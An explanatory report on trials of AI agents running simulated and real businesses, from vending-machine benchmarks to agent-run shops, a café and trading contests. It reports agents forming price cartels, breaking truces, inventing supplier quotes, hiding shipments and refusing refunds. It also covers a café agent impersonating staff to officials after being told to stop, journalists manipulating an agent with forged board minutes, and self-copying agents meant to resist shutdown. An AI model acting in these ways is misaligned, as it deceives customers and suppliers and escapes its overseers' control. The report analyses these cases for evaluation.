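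One wrong idea can spoil months of trading. Claude Opus 4.8 cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322 because it believed that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest, which was false in this simulation. On day 282, Qwen3.7-Max misremembered the year as ending on day 285 and stopped filling empty slots. Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that its shop could not recover, then did nothing in 355 of its remaining 523 chances to act. Unlike the agents that collapsed dramatically in 2025, these kept following a bad policy, which an owner who checks only for errors would find harder to notice.

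The scaffold mattered more here than in the coding tests. Average final assets were 53% higher with Hermes than with ReAct, and seven of the eight models did better with Hermes. Memory may be part of the reason, since an agent that forgets why a product failed can list it again. Each combination of model and scaffold was run three times, so the figure for any one model is rough.

### Why the gap with people differs

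In a 2025 test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 2.6 times as much as the human player. A year and a half later, far better models achieved about a quarter of the human result in MerchantBench. Agents have not become worse at business, so the difference must come from the tests.

The human baseline changed most, and none of its three versions measures how an experienced shopkeeper would do. One beginner with five hours is much easier to beat than three beginners with five days, a proper dashboard and the whole year to learn from their mistakes. The $63,000 in Vending-Bench 2 is a calculation by people who know how the simulation works.

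A business that can grow also magnifies small differences in growth rate. The people in MerchantBench multiplied their starting 3,000 yuan by about 73, and the best agents multiplied it by 20. If growth were steady, those results would require daily rates of 1.18% for the people and 0.82% for the agents. That gap of about a third of a percentage point is enough to give one shop nearly four times the assets of the other. A single vending machine's sales are limited however well it is managed, so an early lead compounds less.

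The results also depend on which models were tested. MerchantBench came out in July 2026 and tested nothing newer than GPT-5.6 Sol. In Vending-Bench 2, GPT-6 Astra made 61% more than GPT-5.6 Sol. The same improvement in MerchantBench would raise GPT-5.6 Sol's result with Hermes from 24% of the human average to about 39%, which would narrow the gap with humans but not close it.

More such tests have followed. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) gives an agent ¥100,000 and up to four shops for a year, and scores six abilities separately, including how well it negotiates and whether it avoids fraud. *AutoVend* (2026) argues for this kind of detail, since a final balance shows little about why an agent succeeded or failed. It shows even less about how the agent treated other people.

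### What the models were told

The agent in Vending-Bench 2 is told to maximize profits and its bank balance over a year, after which its work will be "judged solely on" that balance. This goal is more precise than "make money" because it has an amount to maximize and an end date. But since the balance is the only criterion, the agent gets no credit for dealing honestly.

In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. Each is scored on its own balance. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a prompt also threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on Anthropic's report about that model.

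### Price fixing

An agent that agrees on prices with its rivals can charge more without losing sales, but such agreements are illegal in most countries. Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel in the Arena in early 2026. According to Andon Labs, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview also showed deceptive and power-seeking conduct, and Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than these models. In one run, Opus 4.8's reasoning included the possibility of being reported for collusion and the conclusion that the simulation's rules allowed it. Opus 4.8 then raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%.

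Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a step back in conduct. Claude Fable 5 started every cartel in its five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, and GPT-5.5 never did. Because five games is a small sample, the company did 24 more runs in other internal business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten, so the difference is likely to be real but not certain.

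Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more opportunities to collude. The number of emails doesn't fully explain the difference, because the share in which Fable 5 tried to coordinate prices was also more than double that of Opus 4.8.

In one run, the model ruled out price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". The model evidently recognized the rule it was about to break, so teaching it the law would not have helped.

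### Broken truces

In the next Arena contest, in July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 sold drinks on a busy tourist street in San Francisco. The agents knew that their rivals were AI models but saw only human names for them. They could also complain to a "management" address, which never acted on their reports but always replied that it might or might not do so.

Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, retells TechCrunch's account of an episode in which all three agents were buying bottles at $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, then cut its price to $2.14 once the others had agreed. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but did not report it, and then matched the lower price. Sol then complained to management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified.

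The incentive to cheat on such a deal is strong. Suppose customers buy 90 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest. If three machines all charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and makes a daily profit of $19.50. If one operator cuts its price by one cent, its machine sells all 90 bottles and makes $57.60 a day until the other operators notice.

Across all the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* attributes these counts to Andon Labs, and TechFeed reports the same counts, citing TechCrunch. After breaking one truce, Opus 5 kept Kimi K3 unaware of it for a week while both of Kimi K3's rivals undercut it.

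These counts need some care because an agent can only break agreements it has made, and Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Breaking a price-fixing deal also benefits customers by making drinks cheaper. The harm to customers came from the price fixing itself and from Opus 5's handling of complaints. It paid out $8.54 in refunds across the six games. It also set up as a wholesaler, without being told to, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

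### False quotes and how much they earn

Saying "another supplier charges me less" is an ordinary bargaining move if it is true. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This standard probably misses some lies, but the ones it counts are hard to dismiss as errors.

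Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and had been refused a discount to $1.00. It then told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied a list of real prices by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its last distributor had charged.

GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, and was the first GPT model the company had seen do so. Grok 4.7 went further and wrote in its notes that it would hide duplicate shipments, a policy that can remain there after the reasoning behind it is gone.

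The table sets average balances in Vending-Bench 2 beside the conduct that the company reported, some of it from Arena games.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, joined or proposed cartels in all six Arena games |
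| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about thirty times |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, never accepted a cartel |

The highest earner never lied, so an agent can do well in this test without deceiving anyone. A single lie can still pay, since one supplier matched an invented $1.00 price. Measuring how much dishonesty earns would require running the same model with and without a rule against it. Opus 4.8 lied less than its predecessors and made less profit, but this is poor evidence that honesty reduces profit. Much of the drop came from falling for scams and leaving its machine mostly empty, which are unrelated to honesty.

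### Anthropic's audit of Opus 5

Anthropic published a much more favourable assessment of Opus 5 only days before the Arena results appeared. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among Anthropic's recent models in the company's own audit. It also scored 2.3 for overall misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, a better result than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.

An audit averages over many kinds of situation, while the Arena repeats one that rewards misconduct, so the two sets of results measure different things. Suppose 20 of an audit's 1,000 scenarios involve rivals and a profit target. A model that deceives someone in all 20, and in 1% of the rest, has an overall deception rate of about 3%. A model that deceives someone in 5% of scenarios of every kind has a higher overall rate, but it would be far safer in charge of a vending machine.

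Anthropic also compared Opus 5 with its own earlier models, while the Arena compared it with models from OpenAI and Moonshot. A model can have the lowest rate in its family and still have a high rate in one setting. The two agree on one point. Opus 4.6 had promised customers refunds that it never paid, and Opus 5 did not do this, though it ignored complaints that deserved a refund.

The audit's average is probably the better guide for someone who wants an agent to answer questions or write code. The tea shop owner's agent would have rivals, suppliers and a profit target, so the Arena is a closer match for its job.

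### Did the models think it was a game?

The main objection to all these results is that the models often suspect the business isn't real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". People bluff at poker and betray their allies in board games without becoming dishonest in daily life. An agent that has been told that only its balance counts, and that writes to a management that never acts, might reasonably conclude that it is meant to play ruthlessly.

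In two exploratory runs in 2026, Paras Chopra gave agents a starker instruction, to earn money or "die". One agent stayed within the law, while the other invented an identity. Neither earned anything, and both concluded that they were in a simulation. Two runs with different outcomes can't show whether the threat encouraged the false identity, but they suggest that agents can suspect they are in a simulation outside vending-machine tests too.

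The game explanation fits some of the evidence badly. Models in the same simulation behaved very differently, with GPT-6 Astra, which never lied, at one end of the range and Grok 4.7 at the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to collude on the grounds that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains". Fable 5 itself refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it do so, although a simulated insurer, like a simulated customer, cannot be hurt. Andon Labs guesses that the model avoids easily detected misconduct more than seriously harmful misconduct, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

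Suspecting that it is in a simulation can also make a model look better than it is. Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude because the simulation might punish it, and Andon Labs notes that the model seemed more afraid of the consequences than concerned about ethics. It might have less reason to hold back in a real market if it found that nobody was checking. The results could therefore overstate or understate misconduct in real businesses.

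TechFeed reports that Petersson answered the objection by saying that people can tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that AI models can reliably tell a test from a real business. This seems right, and it matters more than what the models value. Whether a shop is real or simulated, the agent sees emails, a bank balance and the results of tool calls. If an agent is honest whenever it believes its customers are real, but mistakes them for simulated ones one day in fifty, it might cheat them on about seven days a year.

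A direct test of whether agents misbehave because they think they are in a game would change only that belief. Researchers could run the same model in the same market with more or less realistic details, record how often it mentions a simulation, and compare its conduct. If misconduct disappeared as the market became more convincing, the game explanation would gain a lot of support. Without such a test, the results suggest that these models can plan and carry out price fixing and deception when a profit goal rewards them, but how often they would do so in a real business is unknown. Trials with real money, such as Anthropic's shop experiment Project Vend, are less artificial, though an agent may doubt that those are real too.

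## Trials with real shops, paid work and trading accounts

Since 2025, companies have also put agents in charge of real shops, freelance projects and trading accounts. Researchers can rerun a simulated shop as often as they like, but its customers do only what the simulation allows, while real customers can forge documents, invent rules or not turn up. The real shops have mostly lost money, and people have done more of the work than you would expect in an "autonomous business".

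### A shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic set up the trial with Andon Labs and describes it in *Project Vend*. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack.

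The setting was partly staged. Claudius's email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. Andon's staff also stocked the shelves for an hourly fee.

Claudius was good at finding unusual products, such as a Dutch chocolate milk a customer requested, and it turned down orders for sensitive items. Its main weakness was pricing. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

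Staff also talked Claudius into discounts. It gave Anthropic employees 25% off, which would remove all the profit on a drink bought for $3 and priced at $4. When an employee pointed out that Anthropic staff made up 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed with the criticism and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a while it also told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

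On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, although no such person worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional address of the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team.

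Claudius then noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes describe a meeting that never took place, in which security staff explained that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. It then returned to normal work. Anthropic does not know what triggered the confusion or why it ended. Claudius replaced one false belief with another, so its return to work is not good evidence that it could correct itself.

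### Which changes helped

Anthropic attributed many of these mistakes to the scaffold and expected better tools to fix them. Its follow-up, *Project Vend* (December 2025), describes the attempt. The shop ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius also got a database of customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, reminders, and a stock list that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could send payment links to collect money before placing an order. It still could not pay for anything itself, so a person had to see every purchase.

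Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was a procedure that required Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a customer's request for a new product. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic.

A second agent, Clothius, took over custom clothing and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit. Anthropic thinks this worked because the two agents had separate jobs. A manager agent called Seymour Cash was much less useful. It set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions, and after it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled,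 and a full refund gives up four times as much revenue as a 25% discount on the same item.

The manager was also unreliable at simple work. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and gave the gap as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. On some nights the manager and Claudius talked for hours about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same underlying model, so the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots. Voting among copies of a model has a similar limit, because the copies tend to repeat one another's mistakes.

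Anthropic kept adjusting the models, tools and instructions throughout, so the effect of each change cannot be isolated. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have improved its results even with the old scaffold.

People also stopped several bad decisions. An engineer proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January, and Seymour Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the price moved. The agents dropped the plan only when another employee told them that US law has banned onion futures since 1958. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also confused a vote on the manager agent's name with a vote on who should run the business, and announced that an employee called Mihir had been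 elected chief executive. The project's overseers had to reverse that.

### The newsroom kiosk

Anthropic and Andon Labs lent a version of the shop to the Wall Street Journal for three weeks in November and December 2025. Joanna Stern, the reporter who looked after it, described the trial in an article that To Vima republished. The agent started with $1,000 and could make purchases of up to $80 each on its own, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*.

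The first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It kept to its rules while only a few people could talk to it, but then nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. After one of them spent more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, it declared a free-for-all that was meant to last only a day. Another journalist then invented a company rule about privacy in the chat and told the agent to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt, though Stern later returned the PlayStation.

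A games console costs several times the $80 limit, so either a person approved the purchase or the limit did not work as described. A spending limit protects the owner only if the code enforces it and whoever reviews exceptions is willing to refuse them.

After a week, Sonnet 4.5 took over, with Seymour Cash as manager. For a time, it rejected discounts and special requests. Then the journalist who had persuaded the first version that it was a Soviet vending machine produced a document describing the business as a public-benefit corporation meant to bring fun to the newsroom. The journalist also produced fake minutes of a meeting in which the board suspended the manager's powers and all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour Cash, who accepted it after some discussion, and everything became free again.

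Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agent lost track of its goals as its context window filled up. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the trial, also said the model had fewer safeguards than the one the company's customers use. Neither explanation fully accounts for the failure, because anyone in the channel could send a document and the agent had no way to check who had the authority to change its instructions. Two simple controls would have prevented most of the losses: a minimum price enforced by code, and a rule that policy changes must come from one verified account.

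The kiosk had no sensors or locks, so Stern received the deliveries, filled the shelves and recorded the stock. A nearly identical setup was making money in Anthropic's offices. An agent's earnings evidently depend on how hard its customers try to cheat it.

### Luna's shop

Andon Labs moved on to whole businesses in 2026. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and the goal of making a profit. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, and hired staff after phone interviews. Fortune (2026) describes the scaffold as a lead agent with subagents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics.

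The shop opened in April, and Luna failed to schedule any staff for opening day (SFist, 2026). Thirteen days into the venture, *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's voice, described growing revenue, deals with local artists and a new book club. Luna also forecast a profit within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, but the founders thought that unlikely.

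By mid-August, the AI-run shop in San Francisco had made sales but no profit. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quoted an SFGate reporter who had walked in on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers. The shop sold books, board games, soap dispensers and a few snacks. It had $60,000 left of its original $100,000, and its revenue was far below the cost of the model calls.

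The real loss is probably larger than $40,000, because Andon Labs seems to be paying some of the shop's costs separately. Rent alone is $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months. If the shop had also paid for two full-time wages, stock and fitting out, its balance would have fallen well below $60,000. An owner would have to include all these costs to judge whether the business could survive.

It is also unclear how much of the shop Luna runs. Customers had to pick up a telephone and tell Luna what they wanted to buy, which the SFGate reporter found slower than paying the clerk. The clerk told IEEE Spectrum it was "almost like I'm running the store". He sometimes ignored Luna's instructions to check the back room, because going there would leave the sales floor empty. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to remove it. Still, he called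 Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off.

In August, staff at Andon Labs dismissed an employee after reviewing a recommendation from Luna, the AI manager. Headlines presented this as the first time Luna had fired a human, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) draws on the conversation logs to explain that Luna's role was more modest. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and had responded to the lateness with warnings and extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the employee was still a good fit.

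Luna was too lenient here. Petersson said a human manager would probably have dismissed the employee much sooner. The policy was still in Luna's stored notes, but Luna failed to look it up. A timer that reopened the policy after each late arrival might have solved the problem.

Andon Labs employs the staff itself and guarantees their pay, so their livelihoods do not depend on Luna's judgement. This is a sensible protection, but it means the trial cannot show how an agent would treat workers whose wages came out of its own profits.

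### Mona's café

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 and put an agent called Mona in charge. Mona ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and had a budget of just over $21,000. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised jobs, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Baristas made the coffee and served the customers.

Mona made ordering mistakes from the start. It bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff said they could not cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the eggs and of the 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes that Mona ordered for fresh sandwiches. Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered bread too late, so the baristas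 had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought the limited context window was the cause, because Mona forgot an order once the record of it had dropped out of the window.

By May, the café had taken $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that much of the money went on one-off setup costs. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, blames needless supplies, but setup costs seem the more likely explanation because supplies such as napkins and gloves are cheap.

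In a more serious failure than the forgotten orders, Mona emailed the alcohol licensing office under the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Andon Labs told it to stop, and it did it again under another colleague's name. A mail system that lets an agent send only under its own name would prevent this, while an instruction that forbids one false name may not stop the agent from choosing another.

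Petersson said in a conference talk later in the year that Gemini had lost 6,000 on the café in a few months, without giving a currency. Gemini had also granted a customer a 99% discount, which was one reason Andon Labs replaced it with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was much harder to manipulate, perhaps too hard. It refused an influencer's offer to promote the café to 17,000 followers in return for something free.

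GPT-5.5 also made a mistake in reasoning about the café's opening hours. When Andon Labs asked it to justify them, it analysed past sales and concluded that the hours were ideal because there were no sales outside them, even though the café had never been open at other times. To learn whether opening earlier would be profitable, the agent would have had to try it for a few weeks and risk losing money.

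Results seemed to improve after the switch, but the two models worked under different conditions. Gemini ran the café in its opening weeks, when newspapers around the world were writing about it, and GPT-5.5 took over a quieter business. The running total on Andon's chart of the café's profits was still negative, even though the chart leaves out fixed costs.

By 12 November, the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days the model calls cost at least as much as it took in, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). At $10 a sale, that would be less than $100 a day to cover ingredients, rent and a barista. Soon after the opening, *Two Weeks Into the AI-Run Cafe Experiment* (Qahwa World, 2026) had put the number of customers at 50 to 80 a day. The drop is too big to be explained by the difference between counting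 customers and counting sales. Much of the early trade probably came from curiosity about the AI, so it is a poor basis for predicting what an ordinary café would earn.

### Freelance projects

A shop's profit depends on its location and its novelty as well as its manager. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, removes those influences by testing agents on 240 paid projects that freelancers had already completed. The projects come from fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis, and each includes the client's brief, the files the freelancer received and the finished work.

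An agent gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Human judges then compare the agent's version with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the agent's version passes.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Many rejected submissions were incomplete, contained damaged files or were poorly done. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is better treated as a starting point than as an estimate of what the leading agents of late 2026 can do.

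An agent can also do a lot of usable work and still have a low automation rate, because one unacceptable part is enough for a client to reject the whole project. If a project has ten parts and an agent does each acceptably 70% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete only about 3% of projects. A freelancer who used the same agent for first drafts might save hours on nearly all of them. But the automation rate is the relevant measure for an agent that has to make money on its own, since clients don't pay for work they reject.

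### Trading with $10,000

Trading looks like a good test for an agent told to make money, because the result is a single number and the task requires no physical work. In the Alpha Arena contest, which the start-up Nof1 ran from mid-October to early November 2025, six language models each received $10,000 of real money to trade contracts tied to cryptocurrency prices, and they could borrow to increase their bets. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max won with a gain of about 22%, and DeepSeek's model made about 5%. The other four lost money, and GPT-5 lost more than 60%.

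A contest of 17 days can't show whether the winner had any skill. A common measure of traders is the Sharpe ratio $R$, the average yearly return above what cash would earn, divided by the typical variation in yearly returns. After $T$ years, a trader's average return should lie about

$$R\sqrt{T}$$

standard errors above zero. A trader with a ratio of 1, which is very good, needs four years to reach two standard errors, the usual minimum for ruling out luck. Seventeen days is 0.047 years, so the winner of Alpha Arena would have needed a ratio of about 9.

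Luck could easily produce a 22% gain. Suppose a coin's yearly return typically varies by 50%, and an agent with no skill borrows enough to triple its bets. Its return over 17 days would then typically vary by $150\% \times \sqrt{17/365}$, or about 32%. It would gain 22% or more about a quarter of the time. If six such agents traded independently, the chance that at least one would gain that much would be about 82%. The chance would be lower if they made similar bets, which is likely when they all trade the same few coins.

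The losses are not much better as evidence of a lack of skill, except where they come from fees. An agent that trades constantly pays fees whichever way prices move, so even a short contest can show that it trades too often. Organisers could learn more by running several copies of each model through rising and falling markets and comparing the results with a simple rule, such as buying the coins and holding them.

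### Charity and merchandise

In April 2025, AI Village, a project of the nonprofit Sage, gave four agents the goal of choosing a charity and raising as much money for it as they could. Each agent had its own computer, and they shared a group chat. After working a few hours a day for a month, they had raised about $2,000 for Helen Keller International and Malaria Consortium.

The public could watch the agents live and, for much of the time, send them messages. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the agents' fundraising from the appeal of the experiment. Some donors may have given because an AI had asked, and that novelty would be gone once such requests were common. The same problem applies to a later contest in which the agents set up online shops and competed to sell T-shirts and other merchandise. People following the project could suggest designs and buy them, so the sales are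 weak evidence of whether the agents could find customers among strangers.

### Rerunning a real business

Real trials expose agents to pressure that few simulation designers would think to include, such as forged board minutes or a request for a 99% discount. But each business is run only once, and its results depend on more than the model. Mona's café would have had different accounts with the same model in charge if it had opened on a busier street or if newspapers had ignored it.

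The companies involved also have a commercial interest in the results. Anthropic sells the model behind Claudius, and in September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business over to agents. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes Luna's shop as having no clear purpose except as marketing for Andon Labs. The shop's staff did not treat profit as the main aim either. One told Axios, "We're not pushing sales" (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). Anthropic and Andon Labs have both published embarrassing failures in detail, which makes it less likely that they are hiding bad results to protect a product, but odd failures also attract attention, which brings in customers.

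A trial in a real business produces only one history. Andon Labs partly addresses this by copying the business at a chosen moment, with all the agent's records, and continuing the copy as a simulation. It first did this with one of its agent-run radio stations, after Gemini agreed to play a song closely associated with Nazi marches. Andon Labs replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. These replays are far more informative than one incident, though zero in 25 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

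Petersson said the copies also make agents much less likely to suspect a simulation, especially in the first few turns, because their memories come from a real business. The method suits decisions that an agent makes within a few steps, such as whether to accept a forged document. It is less useful for predicting a year's profit, because every customer after the copy is made is simulated.

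## Agents meant to pay for themselves: analysis and public releases

Luna's shop and Mona's café can keep losing money as long as Andon Labs is willing to cover the losses. A self-funding agent would have no such backer, so it would have to earn enough to pay for its own computing and services, and it would stop when the money ran out. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that such agents are a near-term possibility. Several projects claim to have built early versions, but registered agents are much easier to find than agents that have covered their costs.

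### Four properties and four levels

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as an AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and spending resources, with no continuing human involvement. They list four properties of such an agent. It works without live supervision (operational independence), earns and spends its own money without a fixed sponsor (resource autonomy), can move or copy itself between computers so that no single company can easily shut it down (persistence), and changes its methods when conditions change (adaptive capability).

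An agent could acquire these properties in stages, and each stage removes a way of stopping it:

| Level | What the agent does | What still stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks with accounts and computing that a person provides | The person ends the program or cancels its access |
| 2. Self-funding | Controls its own money and earns at least what it spends | The hosting company shuts down its machine |
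| 3. Persistent | Sets up copies of itself elsewhere | Companies close copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revises its own strategy, tools and code | Nothing that any one company or government can do alone |

Luna and Mona are at level 1 because Andon Labs provides their accounts and can withdraw them. An agent can meet the definition without wanting to survive. Qu and colleagues assume that the agent pursues a goal its developer chose, such as steady revenue, and never rewrites that goal.

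### The break-even condition

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue over a day or a week is at least equal to its costs:

$$E[R] \ge C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}.$$

The agent's costs are model calls, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and money wasted on failed attempts. The amount wasted depends on how reliable the agent is.

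Suppose a job pays $50 if the client accepts the work, and each attempt costs $6 whether or not it succeeds. The agent makes two attempts a day and rents a server for $4. If it succeeds with probability $p$, its average daily gain in dollars is

$$2(50p - 6) - 4 = 100p - 16.$$

The agent gains $14 a day at 30% success, breaks even at 16%, and loses $6 a day at 10%. Even at 30%, $8.40 of the $12 it spends on attempts each day goes to work that nobody pays for.

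An agent that makes money on average can still go broke. One that starts with $40 can afford five attempts, counting $2 of server rent for each. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the agent has a 17% chance of failing all five and running out of money. Including the ways it could go broke later, the total risk is about one in four. An agent with no sponsor needs a reserve, because it cannot borrow from a friend as a human freelancer could.

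Competition makes things harder, because other agents can offer the same work for less. The table gives the average daily gain at three prices.

| Price of a job | 10% success | 30% success | 60% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | −$6 | $14 | $44 |
| $25 | −$11 | −$1 | $14 |
| $15 | −$13 | −$7 | $2 |

The agent with a 30% success rate needs at least $26.67 a job to cover its costs, while the agent with a 60% rate needs only half that. An agent therefore has to be reliable compared with its rivals. If a new model raises every agent's success rate from 30% to 60% and the price halves as a result, each agent again gains $14 a day, and clients get most of the benefit.

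Choosing jobs well could help more than a better price. If the 30% agent always succeeds at three jobs in ten and always fails at the rest, it could gain $84 a day by identifying the jobs it can do beforehand and taking only those. It would need enough of these jobs, and a way to recognise them that costs less than attempting them.

### What stands in the way

Qu and colleagues acknowledge a lack of evidence that agents can sustain their earnings. They cite tests in which agents' work on some tasks was worth more than it cost, including the Remote Labor Index, where agents at first failed nearly every project. In these tests, agents receive one job at a time. A freelancer also has to find clients, agree on a price and get paid, and may pursue several jobs for each one won.

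Their example of actual income is an agent that, according to its maker's LinkedIn post, published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about ten cents a post. They also mention a model that costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 for a continuous week. An agent with that income and running cost would have about $32 left for all other expenses, and one good week is weak evidence of what it would earn in later weeks.

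Another barrier is that many websites ban automated accounts, check identities or set puzzles meant to stop programs. An agent that loses its account immediately loses its income but still has to pay for its server. It also loses the reviews that brought it clients and has to start again without them.

An agent that takes jobs from strangers can be robbed, because it has to read what they send, and a prompt injection hidden there could make it transfer its funds. A single theft of $140 would wipe out ten days' gains for the 30% agent.

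Markets also change, so work that pays well in March may pay badly in June. An agent that changes its strategy after every bad day may abandon one that works. Judging a strategy properly can take months, as with the tea shop's advert, and an agent with a $40 reserve would rarely have that much time.

### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, the best-known AI agent with money of its own, did not earn that money by working. Andy Ayrey, an artist and researcher from New Zealand, built it in 2024 from one of Meta's Llama models and used it to write posts for the social network X. Walker (2025) reports in *An AI became a crypto millionaire* that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin that summer.

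On 10 October 2024, an anonymous account replied to one of Truth Terminal's posts with a link to GOAT, a new memecoin (a joke cryptocurrency whose price depends almost entirely on attention). Traders sent large amounts of GOAT to Ayrey and his bot, hoping they would promote it, and they did. Ten days later, Truth Terminal's 1.93 million tokens reached 52 cents each, making them worth about $1 million on paper. Walker gives two figures for the later peak of its holdings, about $50 million and more than $66 million.

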